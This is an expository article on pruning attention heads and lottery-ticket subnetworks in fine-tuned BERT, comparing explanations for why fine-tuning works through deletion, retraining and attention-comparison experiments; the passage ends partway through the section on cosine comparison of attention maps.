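# Head pruning and lottery-ticket subnetworks in fine-tuned BERT

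## BERT, fine-tuning and three explanations of why it works

BERT is a language model that four researchers at Google released in 2018. It turns each word in a text into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Google trained it once, for a long time, on unlabelled text. Anyone could then use a set of labelled examples and about an hour on a specialised chip to adapt it to a particular task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) reported in *BERT* that this method gave the best results to date on eleven language tasks.

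It was less clear why pre-training BERT and then fine-tuning it works so well. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of the model and still found its success easier to document than to explain. From 2019 on, some researchers approached the question by deleting parts of fine-tuned BERT models, or retraining fragments of them, and measuring what the remainder could do. A surprising amount of the model proved dispensable. How this bears on BERT's success depends on what kind of parts were deleted, how large they were, and what one thinks fine-tuning does.

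### Inside BERT-base

Most of the experiments use BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, which has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, or weights. Text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Every input begins with a classification token, CLS. If the input has two sentences, a separator token, SEP, marks the boundary between them. Each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers, the sum of three learned vectors for the token itself, its position and the sentence it belongs to.

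Each layer then updates all the vectors in two steps. First, attention moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward network, the MLP block, processes each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, introduced this design, called the Transformer.

A layer of BERT-base contains 12 attention heads working in parallel. In a notation close to that of Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, a head $h$ takes the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of all tokens, together with the vector $q$ of the token it is updating, and computes

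$$\mathrm{Att}_h(\mathbf{x}, q) = W_o^h \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i \, W_v^h x_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(\frac{(W_q^h q)^\top (W_k^h x_i)}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

The matrices $W_q$ and $W_k$ shrink the vectors from 768 numbers to 64, and the dot product of the two results measures how relevant token $i$ is to the token being updated. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to one. Plots of "attention patterns" show these weights. $W_v$ extracts 64 numbers from each token, and the head averages them using the weights $\alpha_i$. $W_o$ then expands the average back to 768 numbers.

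The attention output of the whole layer is a sum over its heads:

$$\mathrm{MHAtt}(\mathbf{x}, q) = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \xi_h \, \mathrm{Att}_h(\mathbf{x}, q)$$

In the intact model every $\xi_h$ equals 1. Setting one of them to 0 deletes that head and leaves the other eleven terms of the sum alone. (Vaswani and colleagues wrote the layer as a concatenation of head outputs followed by one large matrix, which comes to the same thing.)

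The MLP block widens each vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a simple nonlinear function and narrows it back to 768. The attention step and the MLP block each have a residual connection, which adds the step's input to its output. So if an experimenter deletes a head, or even a whole MLP block, the vectors still pass through the network with everything the other parts have added to them.

Each head has four matrices of 768 × 64 entries, or 196,608 weights, and all 144 heads together have about 28 million. Each MLP block has 2 × 768 × 3,072 weights, about 4.7 million, which is as many as 24 heads. The 12 MLP blocks together have about 57 million. The table of token vectors has another 23 million, and the rest are in smaller components.

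Attention heads therefore hold about a quarter of BERT-base's weights. Michel and colleagues put the share at roughly a third, which is right if the token embeddings are excluded. Deleting every second head removes about 14 million weights and leaves 87 percent of the network in place, so saying that half of BERT's heads are dispensable is a much weaker claim than saying that half of the network is.

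### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining, the first round of training, used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. In the main exercise, the training program picked 15 percent of the tokens at random, and BERT had to predict them from the words on both sides. The program replaced most of the chosen tokens with a mask symbol, swapped a tenth for random tokens and left another tenth unchanged. In a second exercise, BERT had to predict from the final vector of the CLS token whether the second of two passages came after the first in the source document.

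Fine-tuning, the second round of training, adds a new classifier on top of the final CLS vector. The classifier is a single, randomly initialized matrix with one row of 768 weights per possible answer, so a task with three answers adds 2,304 weights to the 110 million pretrained ones. Training on the labelled examples then adjusts all the weights together. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the data for each task, producing a separate fine-tuned copy of the model each time.

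Fine-tuning can change all the pretrained weights, so it doesn't guarantee that the model keeps what it learned in pretraining. Devlin and colleagues point out that the CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, because it has only been trained to predict whether one passage follows another. Some change is therefore unavoidable, since fine-tuning must at least get the information the task needs into that vector.

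### GLUE

The tasks in these experiments come mostly from GLUE, a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) put together from nine existing English datasets. The training-set sizes in the table below come from Devlin and colleagues, except the one for WNLI, which comes from Wang and colleagues. The last column gives the score for always giving the most common answer, as reported in one of the main pruning studies, *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky, 2020).

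| Task | What the model judges | Training examples | Metric in the pruning study | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 | Matthews correlation | 0.00 |
| SST-2 | whether a line from a film review is positive | 67,000 | accuracy | 0.51 |
| MRPC | whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,500 | accuracy | 0.68 |
| QQP | whether two Quora questions mean the same | 363,000 | accuracy | 0.63 |
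| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 5,700 | Pearson correlation | 0.02 |
| MNLI | whether a sentence entails another, contradicts it or neither | 392,000 | accuracy | 0.35 |
| QNLI | whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 108,000 | accuracy | 0.51 |
| RTE | whether a sentence entails another | 2,500 | accuracy | 0.53 |
| WNLI | what a pronoun refers to | 634 | accuracy | 0.56 |

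The Matthews correlation ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing, and suits tasks where one answer is more common than the other. The official benchmark also reports the F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) for the two paraphrase tasks, and a rank correlation for STS-B. It averages the metrics within each task, then averages the task scores with equal weight. On the test sets without WNLI, BERT-base averaged 79.6, with 84.6 on MNLI and 52.1 on CoLA. OpenAI's GPT, the best earlier system, averaged 75.1.

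The last column helps in interpreting a pruned model's score. A model that scores 68 percent on MRPC does no better than a constant answer, while the same score on MNLI is about twice what a constant answer would get. WNLI is best ignored because its development set reuses training sentences in a way that lowers the score of a model that memorises them. Devlin and colleagues also left the task out.

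### Pruning and the lottery ticket hypothesis

Pruning a network means fixing some of its weights at zero. A mask of zeros and ones records which parts stay. The remaining network is called a subnetwork, and its sparsity is the share of weights removed.

Structured pruning removes whole units. In BERT-base these are the 144 attention heads and the 12 MLP blocks, so the mask has 156 entries. Researchers usually choose which units to remove by an importance score, which estimates how sensitive the model's error is to each mask entry. Unstructured pruning removes single weights anywhere in the network, usually those closest to zero. It can therefore remove as many weights as structured pruning does while keeping part of every head, which structured pruning can't do because it keeps or removes each head whole.

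Researchers had known for decades that trained networks survive heavy pruning. Training the small network from scratch usually went badly, though, and Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found an exception. They initialised a network at random, trained it, deleted its smallest weights, and reset the survivors to exactly the values they had held before training. Then they trained this subnetwork alone. It did as well as the full network, or better. (Repeating the cycle several times, a procedure now known as iterative magnitude pruning, gave smaller subnetworks than pruning in one go.)

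The lottery ticket hypothesis concerns randomly initialised networks. Suppose that a full network with starting weights $\theta_0$ reaches its lowest validation loss at step $j$ of training, with test accuracy $a$. Under the hypothesis, there is a mask $m$ that keeps only a small part of the weights, such that the subnetwork $m \odot \theta_0$, trained with the mask fixed, reaches its own lowest validation loss at some step $j' \le j$, with test accuracy $a' \ge a$. Such a subnetwork is called a winning ticket.

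The name "lottery ticket" comes from a control experiment in which Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random starting values. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, with 21 percent of the weights left, the original ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster than the redrawn one and was half a percentage point more accurate. To train this well, the surviving weights needed their original starting values as well as the mask. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that ordinary training finds and trains such a subset, but said they had not tested this.

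In the digit network, the starting weights contain no knowledge. The mask carries some information because training selected it, but the weights themselves can only help by being easy to train. BERT's starting weights $\theta_0$ have been pre-trained on 3.3 billion words, so a ticket may also win because it contains something that the task can use directly.

The control changes too. Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, note that "drawing again" no longer has an exact meaning when the original weights did not come from a random distribution. They replaced the weights with ordinary random values in one control and with the pretrained values shuffled within each layer in another. The experiment still involves some chance because the new classifier starts from random values, which Prasanna and colleagues varied from run to run.

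### Reuse, construction or a good starting point

The *reuse explanation* holds that pretraining has already built the mechanisms a task needs, and that fine-tuning selects or strengthens them. This is appealing because predicting missing text should reward a model for tracking grammar and reference. In their survey, Rogers and colleagues describe a BERT head whose attention, used directly as a classifier, identifies expressions that refer to the same thing about as well as a rule-based system. But finding a mechanism in the model does not show that a fine-tuned classifier relies on it. Rogers and colleagues also report that extra training on parsing before the final task made little difference to performance on that task, which is odd if the tasks depend heavily on syntax.

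According to the *construction explanation*, fine-tuning builds mechanisms that the pretrained model did not have. The most suggestive early evidence comes from *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (2019), by Hao, Dong and colleagues, who fine-tuned the 24-layer BERT-large and then restored groups of eight layers to their pretrained values. On MNLI, restoring the lowest eight layers barely changed accuracy (86.7 percent, against 86.5 before), while restoring the top eight reduced it to 32.9 percent, which is chance for three answers. The fine-tuned model therefore depended on the changes to its upper layers for this task. This does not prove that those changes created a new mechanism, because the classifier had learned to read the fine-tuned output, and a change in how the top layers pass on old information would have caused the same drop.

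Hao and colleagues argued mainly for the *starting-point explanation*, which holds that pretrained weights help because they are easy to optimise from, whatever mechanisms they contain. They compared fine-tuning with training the same architecture from random weights on four GLUE tasks. Training from random weights took 8 or 16 passes over the data instead of 3 to 5, and tended to finish with a higher training error. Plots of the error around the two end points showed a wide, flat valley after fine-tuning and a narrow one after training from scratch. These plots support the starting-point explanation but don't rule out reuse, because a network full of useful mechanisms would also be an easy place to start. In *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, an essay in The Gradient on her own pruning experiments, Rogers raises the related possibility that performance depends less on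 linguistic knowledge than on how well the classifier's random start suits the pretrained weights.

A simple version of the starting-point explanation, which is easier to test, is that pretraining does little more than bring the weights to a good scale, since transformers are sensitive to the size of their initial weights. If so, shuffling the weights within a layer should do no harm, because it keeps every value and destroys only the arrangement. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) tried this on transformers pretrained on algorithmically generated data. Shuffling greatly reduced performance on addition and on a task called Haystack, but part of the benefit survived for sorting and language modelling. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) ran the test with ten random seeds and found that the benefit disappeared on every task except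 sorting, where part of it again survived. The latest test, in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), also tried fresh random values with the same mean and variance as the trained ones in each block of weights. The shuffled weights and the fresh values both did slightly better than a plain random start, but neither came near the almost perfect accuracy of the intact weights.

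None of these models is BERT, and most of the tasks are artificial, though language modelling, the task closest to BERT's own training, is not. Still, scale alone looks like a poor explanation. A subtler version is still possible, in which the arrangement of the weights matters, but only because it makes training go smoothly.

### What each explanation predicts

Four kinds of experiment provide evidence for choosing among the three explanations. Researchers have removed parts of fine-tuned models, compared attention before and after fine-tuning, retrained subnetworks from the pretrained weights, and replaced those weights with random ones.

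| Experiment | Reuse | Construction | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing parts | Damage is worst where pretraining put the relevant mechanism; repeated runs and related tasks need the same parts | Damage is worst where fine-tuning changed the most; repeated runs may build in different places | No fixed set of parts matters; it can differ from run to run |
| Comparing attention | Heads that matter for the task keep their patterns | Heads that matter acquire new patterns, unless the new work is in the MLP blocks | Patterns persist because weights move little, whether or not the heads matter |
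| Retraining subnetworks | Subnetworks that contain the mechanism recover; the others lag | Almost any subnetwork of sufficient size recovers, given enough labelled data | Almost any subnetwork recovers, unless pruning has spoiled the starting point |
| Random weights instead of pretrained ones | Large loss, worst where labelled examples are few | Small loss where labelled examples are plentiful | Slower training and a worse result |

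The predictions are less distinct than a table makes them look, mainly because pretraining may have left many copies of each mechanism spread over the network. A random selection of heads would then nearly always include a copy, so under the reuse explanation, too, almost any subnetwork would recover. Repeated runs could also settle on different copies and so need different heads. Unchanged attention patterns are ambiguous because they are expected under both reuse and a good starting point. Replacing the pretrained weights is the best of the four tests for isolating construction, but it removes both the mechanisms and the favourable starting point, so a drop in performance could come from losing either.

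The explanations also do not exclude each other. The clearest example comes from image recognition. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) cut the images of a new task into blocks, down to single pixels, and shuffled them so that the visual features a network had learned in pretraining became useless. On photographs and clip art, the pretrained network's advantage in accuracy shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if it had been reusing features. It still trained faster even when the pixels were shuffled and there were no visual features left to reuse. They also found that layers near the input held general features and upper layers were more specialised, which fits the layer experiment on BERT-large.

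The balance also depends on the task. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) compared pretrained weights with random weights that matched only their statistics. How much of the benefit came from reuse depended on the dataset's size, its similarity to the pretraining images, and the architecture. Vision transformers gained far more from reuse than convolutional networks did. GLUE datasets also vary widely in size. MNLI and RTE both test entailment, but MNLI has more than 150 times as many training examples, so a model might learn something new for MNLI and have to rely on what it learned in pretraining for RTE.

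## Removing attention heads from a fine-tuned BERT

The simplest of the four kinds of experiment is to delete parts of a fine-tuned model and measure what it loses. Michel and colleagues did this to the attention heads of BERT-base after fine-tuning it on MNLI, the large entailment task. To delete a head, they set its mask variable $\xi_h$ to zero. They then measured accuracy, without further training, on validation examples from the same genres as the training data. They ran the same tests on a translation model with 6 layers and 16 heads per layer. How much accuracy BERT loses depends heavily on whether heads are removed one at a time or together.

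### One head at a time

When BERT's 144 heads were masked one at a time, accuracy usually stayed close to that of the intact model and sometimes rose. The paper shows these results as a histogram and does not say how many heads made a significant difference. In the translation model's encoder, the half that reads the source sentence, 8 of 96 heads had a statistically significant effect, and removing four of those eight improved the translations.

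The small differences between BERT's heads were not all noise. Michel and colleagues repeated the test on MNLI's second validation set, which comes from other genres, and the effects of removing each head correlated above 0.5 between the two sets. But both measurements come from the same fine-tuned model, so they don't show whether a second fine-tuning run would depend on the same heads. The reuse and starting-point explanations differ on this point.

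### One head in a layer

In a harsher test, they deleted 11 of the 12 heads in one layer and left the other layers alone. They tried each head as the survivor and reported the best result. The changes in MNLI accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.53 | −0.29 | −0.52 | +0.05 | −0.72 | −0.96 | +0.07 | −0.19 | −0.12 |

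None of these changes is significant at p < 0.01. Choosing the surviving head on 5,000 separate training examples gave nearly the same figures, so the result does not come from overfitting the choice of head to the validation set. Still, nine of the twelve changes are losses and four are larger than half a point, so there may well be small, real losses that the test could not confirm.

One head per layer is not always enough. The translation model's encoder-decoder attention connects the translation to the source sentence. Removing all but the best head from its last layer lowered the model's BLEU score by 13.56 points, from about 36. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

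### The importance score

Removing heads from several layers at once requires some order of removal, since nobody can test all $2^{144}$ combinations. Michel and colleagues ranked heads by how sensitive the loss is to their mask variables:

$$I_h = \operatorname*{mean}_{x} \, \lvert s_h(x) \rvert, \qquad s_h(x) = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on example $x$, $s_h(x)$ is its slope with respect to the mask variable, and the mean runs over the training data or a sample of it. To get a form that is easy to compute, write $u_h = \xi_h \, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ for the term that head $h$ adds to its layer's sum. The loss depends on $\xi_h$ only through $u_h$, so the chain rule gives

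$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} = \left(\frac{\partial u_h}{\partial \xi_h}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial u_h} = \mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial u_h}$$

In the intact model $\xi_h = 1$, so $u_h$ is just the head's output, and

$$I_h = \operatorname*{mean}_{x} \, \left| \mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)} \right|$$

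One mask variable controls the head at every word position, so $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ here means the head's outputs at all positions joined into one vector. A head scores high if its output is large and points in a direction that affects the loss.

The score also approximates the effect of deleting a head. If the loss were linear in $\xi_h$ between 0 and 1, deleting the head would change the loss by $-\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial \xi_h$. One forward and one backward pass per example give this estimate for all 144 heads, whereas measuring the deletions directly takes 144 separate runs.

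The absolute value keeps examples where a head helps from cancelling out those where it hurts, but it also gives a consistently harmful head as high a score as a consistently useful one. Finally, Michel and colleagues divided each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer. A head's rank therefore depends partly on the other heads in its layer, and even a layer that matters little will have some heads with high scores.

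### Removing heads across the whole model

They then removed heads from all layers together, 10 percent at a time, starting with the lowest scores. On MNLI, BERT could lose about 40 percent of its heads, or 58 of 144, without noticeable harm. Beyond that, accuracy fell sharply. The curves for three other tasks show that it could lose more, about 50 percent on CoLA and MRPC and 60 percent on SST-2. The translation model could lose only 20 percent.

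Ranking the heads by the measured change in accuracy when each was deleted alone worked less well than ranking them by $I_h$, even though $I_h$ only estimates the effect of a deletion. This suggests that the effect of deleting one head doesn't reliably predict the effect of deleting many.

The MNLI curve was published without a table of values, but Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021) repeated the procedure on the validation set from other genres and reported the numbers in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*. Accuracy was 84.38 percent with 132 heads left and 83.50 with 84 left, when about 40 percent of the heads had been removed. It fell to 79.26 with 48 heads, 47.54 with 24 and 40.59 with 12, not far above the 35 percent for always giving the most common answer. The twelve single-layer changes in the table above add up to a loss of only 3.3 points, so a BERT with one head in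 each layer would score about 81 if the layers were independent. The comparison is rough because the 12 heads kept by the ranking may not be spread one to a layer, but a gap of 40 points is hard to explain that way.

Citations of the study by Michel and colleagues tend to combine three different claims: that most heads can be removed individually, that a layer can run on one head, and that most heads can be removed at once. For BERT on MNLI, the experiments support the first two claims but count against the third, at least without retraining. Michel and colleagues wrote that "the majority of heads must remain to avoid catastrophic drops in performance", though SST-2 looks like an exception. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), for example, cites the study for the finding that many heads are redundant and that pruning them does little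 harm, without mentioning how many heads at a time.

### Why two dispensable heads can be indispensable together

A small example shows how the claims differ. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and each of two heads adds 2 to the log-odds of the correct one (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the wrong one). Nothing else affects the answer. If the total log-odds are $z$, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$.

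| Heads present | Log-odds | Probability of correct answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Either one | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |

Removing both heads reduces accuracy to chance, although each looks dispensable when removed alone. Removing only one raises the loss slightly but doesn't change the answer, so accuracy stays the same.

The importance score has the same problem. In the intact model, the derivative of the loss with respect to either mask variable has magnitude $2/(1+e^4)$, or 0.036. Adding both estimates to the intact model's loss predicts a loss of 0.090 with both heads removed, but the true loss is 0.693. After one head is removed, the other's score rises to $2/(1+e^2)$, or 0.238, more than six times its original value. This is a reason to recompute the scores during pruning, as Li and colleagues describe.

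The two heads may do different things. One might respond to a negation and the other to a repeated name. Removing either can still have little effect if both favour the right answer and the loss is nearly flat once the model strongly favours that answer. So if a model still performs well after a head is removed, that doesn't show that pretraining stored the same mechanism twice.

### Compensation by later components

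In that example, the second head contributes the same amount whether or not the first is there. In a real network, deleting a head changes the input to later parts of the network, and their output can change in a way that compensates for the loss. If so, a small drop in accuracy understates the deleted head's contribution to the intact model. This is probably the main objection to using deletion experiments to measure importance.

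The evidence comes from models that predict the next token. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied one with 7 billion parameters on prompts that call for a fact. They first measured each layer's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the final score of the model's top-ranked token if the layers in between don't change their outputs. They then replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the direct effect, although one would expect it to fall by at least that much, since later layers may also rely on the replaced output. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the top-ranked token's score also lowered it less. The researchers had trained the model without dropout,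 which switches off random units during training, so dropout can't explain these changes.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing with single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair. It was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

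Some of this compensation comes from layer normalisation, which rescales a transformer's vectors to a standard size, rather than from backup mechanisms. Deleting a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 percent of the self-repair to this. They studied one head of a small model on the 2 percent of tokens to which it contributed most. Setting the head's output to zero, as Michel and colleagues did, led to amplification on all of these tokens, while replacing it with the head's output from unrelated text led to amplification on 91 percent. BERT also normalises its vectors after every attention step and every MLP block, so rescaling could explain part of its tolerance for missing heads.

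Some heads also act as real backups for others. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes removing three heads in GPT-2 Small that copy a name into the answer. Several later heads that had contributed little then began to contribute.

Self-repair doesn't matter to anyone who just wants a smaller model, because a head that others can replace is safe to delete. It matters more for understanding what fine-tuning does, because a mechanism from pretraining could be at work in the intact classifier and still look dispensable when deleted. But self-repair is partial, and it evidently does not preserve BERT's accuracy on MNLI once most heads are gone. The studies of self-repair also used a different kind of model, so how much of it happens in BERT, if any, is an open question.

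### Pruning with further training

BERT can do with far fewer heads if the remaining weights may adjust. The method that most later work builds on comes from translation. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, multiplied each head's output by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1 and learned the gates along with the weights. They wanted to penalise the number of open gates, but a count has no useful gradient. So they made each gate random, with some probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1, and trained on

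$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \phi) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta, \phi) + \lambda \sum_h \left(1 - P(g_h = 0 \mid \phi_h)\right)$$

where $\theta$ are the model's weights and $\phi_h$ sets the odds for gate $h$. The sum is the expected number of heads still in use, and a larger $\lambda$ removes more of them. In practice nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed.

They pruned heads from the 48 in the encoder of a trained English–Russian model, keeping the decoder fixed so that it could not take over the lost functions. The model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model on a standard translation dataset with ten heads left, and dropped 0.25 BLEU on film subtitles with four left.

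The last heads to be pruned tended to have specialized functions. Some attended to the neighbouring word, some linked verbs to their subjects or objects, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. All of these functions were still present with 17 heads left. When fewer remained, some functions moved to other heads, and heads that had tracked position began to track syntax as well. Further training therefore changes what the heads do, as well as revealing which ones mattered. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out that Michel's test holds the other heads fixed while Voita's lets them adapt, and that if they adapt too much, the remaining heads no longer correspond to those of the original model.

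Voita and colleagues also trained the pruned architectures from random weights. Their most heavily pruned model on the standard dataset kept 26 of 144 heads across encoder and decoder and scored 28.90 BLEU, against 29.6 for the full model. The same architecture trained from scratch scored 28.41, so keeping the trained weights gave a modest advantage of about half a BLEU point. This model had no separate pretraining, so the result is weak evidence of how much a pruned BERT benefits from keeping its weights.

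Li and colleagues extended the comparison to BERT and MNLI. Their own method learns an importance weight for every head, adds random noise to these weights, and keeps the top $K$ heads. A temperature setting makes the choice soft at first and gradually hardens it, so gradient descent can adjust the importance weights and training still ends with exactly $K$ heads. They tested the method both on a fine-tuned model whose own weights were frozen and during fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

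| Heads left | Michel's score, weights frozen | Learned choice, weights frozen | Voita's gates, weights trained | Learned choice, weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 84.24 | 83.27 | 84.42 | 84.41 |
| 72 | 82.47 | 82.95 | 83.93 | 83.48 |
| 48 | 79.26 | 79.10 | 83.24 | 83.22 |
| 24 | 47.54 | 70.72 | 81.02 | 81.54 |
| 12 | 40.59 | 56.29 | 76.91 | 79.74 |
| 4 | 33.49 | 42.64 | 73.12 | 75.06 |
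| 1 | 34.28 | 43.28 | 62.09 | 61.79 |

The sharp drop that Michel and colleagues saw comes partly from how they ranked the heads. With 24 heads left, a better choice of heads recovers 23 points without changing the weights, and training the weights adds another 11. With 12 heads left, the better choice adds 16 points and training adds 23, so the result depends more on retraining as more heads are removed. This split is approximate because the two versions of the learned method may not choose the same heads. With a single head, information can move between words at only one point in the network, but the model still reaches about 62 percent when the weights can adapt.

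The model with 12 heads runs about a third faster than full BERT but is only about 24 percent smaller, since most of BERT's weights lie outside the heads.

Dutta, Gupta and Agarwal (2024), in *VTrans*, learned masks for token vectors, MLP blocks and whole layers as well as heads. They also trained the small model to imitate the full one. BERT-base shrank from 109 million parameters to 28 million, and its accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5 to 83.8. A faster version that used about 3 percent of the data scored 79.3, and one that also froze nearly all the weights scored 72.1, so updating the weights added about 7 points with the same small amount of data. Scores fell more on other tasks. On CoLA, which has far fewer training examples, the fully trained version fell from 61.2 to 43.3. The paper doesn't count surviving heads separately, so these results can't be compared with the table above.

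It is less clear when heads become dispensable. Michel and colleagues pruned a smaller translation model at different points in its training. In the first two passes over the data, quality fell steadily with every head removed, suggesting that all were about equally important. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40 percent of the heads while the model kept 85 to 90 percent of its score. *Losing Heads in the Lottery* (2020) similarly reports that removing up to three-quarters of a translation model's heads early in training led to an average loss of only 0.1 BLEU, but removing them before training lowered quality. Pruning a fine-tuned BERT can't show whether its heads became dispensable during pretraining or fine-tuning, because the model has already been through both.

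### Does it matter which heads go?

If retraining recovers so much accuracy, the choice of heads may hardly matter. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) tested this in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads* by zeroing random subsets of heads and fine-tuning BERT for 10 passes over the data. They averaged three random draws for each setting. With half the heads removed, MNLI accuracy was 83.02 percent, against 83.69 for the full model, and the average drop across four tasks was less than one point. With 90 percent removed, MNLI accuracy was 75.08 percent.

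Compared with the table above, these numbers suggest that careful selection adds almost nothing at 50 percent and about five points at 90 percent. The two studies used different validation sets and training schedules, so the five-point figure is only a rough estimate.

Voita and colleagues had found that in translation, the heads in certain layers were more important than others, so Budhraja and colleagues compared a version that kept more heads in those layers with one that kept fewer. With 40 percent of all heads pruned, the version that kept fewer heads in those layers scored higher, 29.57 BLEU against 29.17. With 75 percent pruned, it scored slightly lower, 28.35 against 28.48. This experiment tested heads' importance by layer, so it doesn't show that scores for individual heads, such as $I_h$, are useless.

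They then measured how much each head's weights changed during fine-tuning, to see whether any heads had compensated for the pruned ones, but no group stood out. When they had pruned whole layers, the average change differed by less than 10 percent between any two layers. The size of a change is a crude measure, since a small change in the right place could matter more than a large one elsewhere.

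Random halves of the heads do about equally well, which all three explanations allow. The choice of tasks also made construction easier, because the four used (MNLI, QQP, QNLI and SST-2) are the largest in GLUE. Budhraja and colleagues left out the small tasks because their results are noisy. The small tasks would have been a more telling test, because they give a model the fewest examples from which to build anything new.

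### Which layers can spare their heads

The position of a head seems to matter somewhat, though the studies agree only about the middle layers. When Li and colleagues pruned BERT during fine-tuning, heads in the top three layers were removed first and those in layers 3 to 7 mostly stayed. Budhraja and colleagues found no consistent difference between removing all heads from the top layers and removing them from the bottom ones, but in 14 of 16 comparisons, removing them from middle layers did more harm than removing them from the same number of layers at the two ends. On SST-2, accuracy was 87.84 percent after removing the heads of the middle six layers and 92.31 percent after removing those of the top three and bottom three.

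*High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025), which studies newer language models, offers a reason why upper heads might matter less. It argues that the vectors of different tokens grow more alike towards the top of the network. The dot products between them then become nearly constant, so the softmax gives every token about the same weight and the head computes a plain average. But pruning can also remove most of the lower heads. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) pruned GPT-2 down to the parts needed for a narrow number-comparison task. It kept 3 of 12 heads in the first layer and none in the second, along with parts of the MLP blocks in both. Heads that are unnecessary for one such task may be essential for general text, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

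More recent studies also vary how they disable heads and how many they disable at once. For example, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) makes attention uniform in random sets of 4, 6 or all 8 heads in a layer instead of deleting the heads. Disabling several heads together guards against the two-head problem better than testing them one at a time.

Hao and colleagues found that undoing fine-tuning in the top eight layers of BERT-large reduced MNLI accuracy to chance, yet pruning removes heads from the top layers of BERT-base first. The essential fine-tuning changes may be mostly in the MLP blocks, which head pruning leaves in place, or in a few upper heads. Alternatively, training may shift the computation to lower layers as upper heads are removed. Deleting heads can't show which of these explanations is correct.

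## Comparing attention before and after fine-tuning

Deletion experiments can't separate what fine-tuning changed from what was there before. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues compared the two stages directly in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019). They gave the same inputs to pretrained BERT-base and to copies fine-tuned on seven GLUE tasks (all except CoLA and WNLI), and measured how much each head's attention had changed. The largest changes were near the top of the network. The lower layers may still have changed in other ways, because attention weights determine only where a head takes information from, and fine-tuning can also change the matrices that determine what it extracts.

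### The cosine comparison

For an input of $n$ tokens, a head's attention weights fill an $n \times n$ table called an attention map. Row $i$ holds the weights the head uses to update token $i$, and adds up to one. Kovaleva and colleagues laid the rows end to end, giving a list of $n^2$ numbers. They then computed the cosine similarity between the pretrained list $a$ and the fine-tuned list $b$:

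$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

Attention weights are never negative, so the result lies between 0 (no overlap) and 1 (identical maps). It was averaged over the validation examples, or over a random sample of 1,000 of them for the larger tasks.

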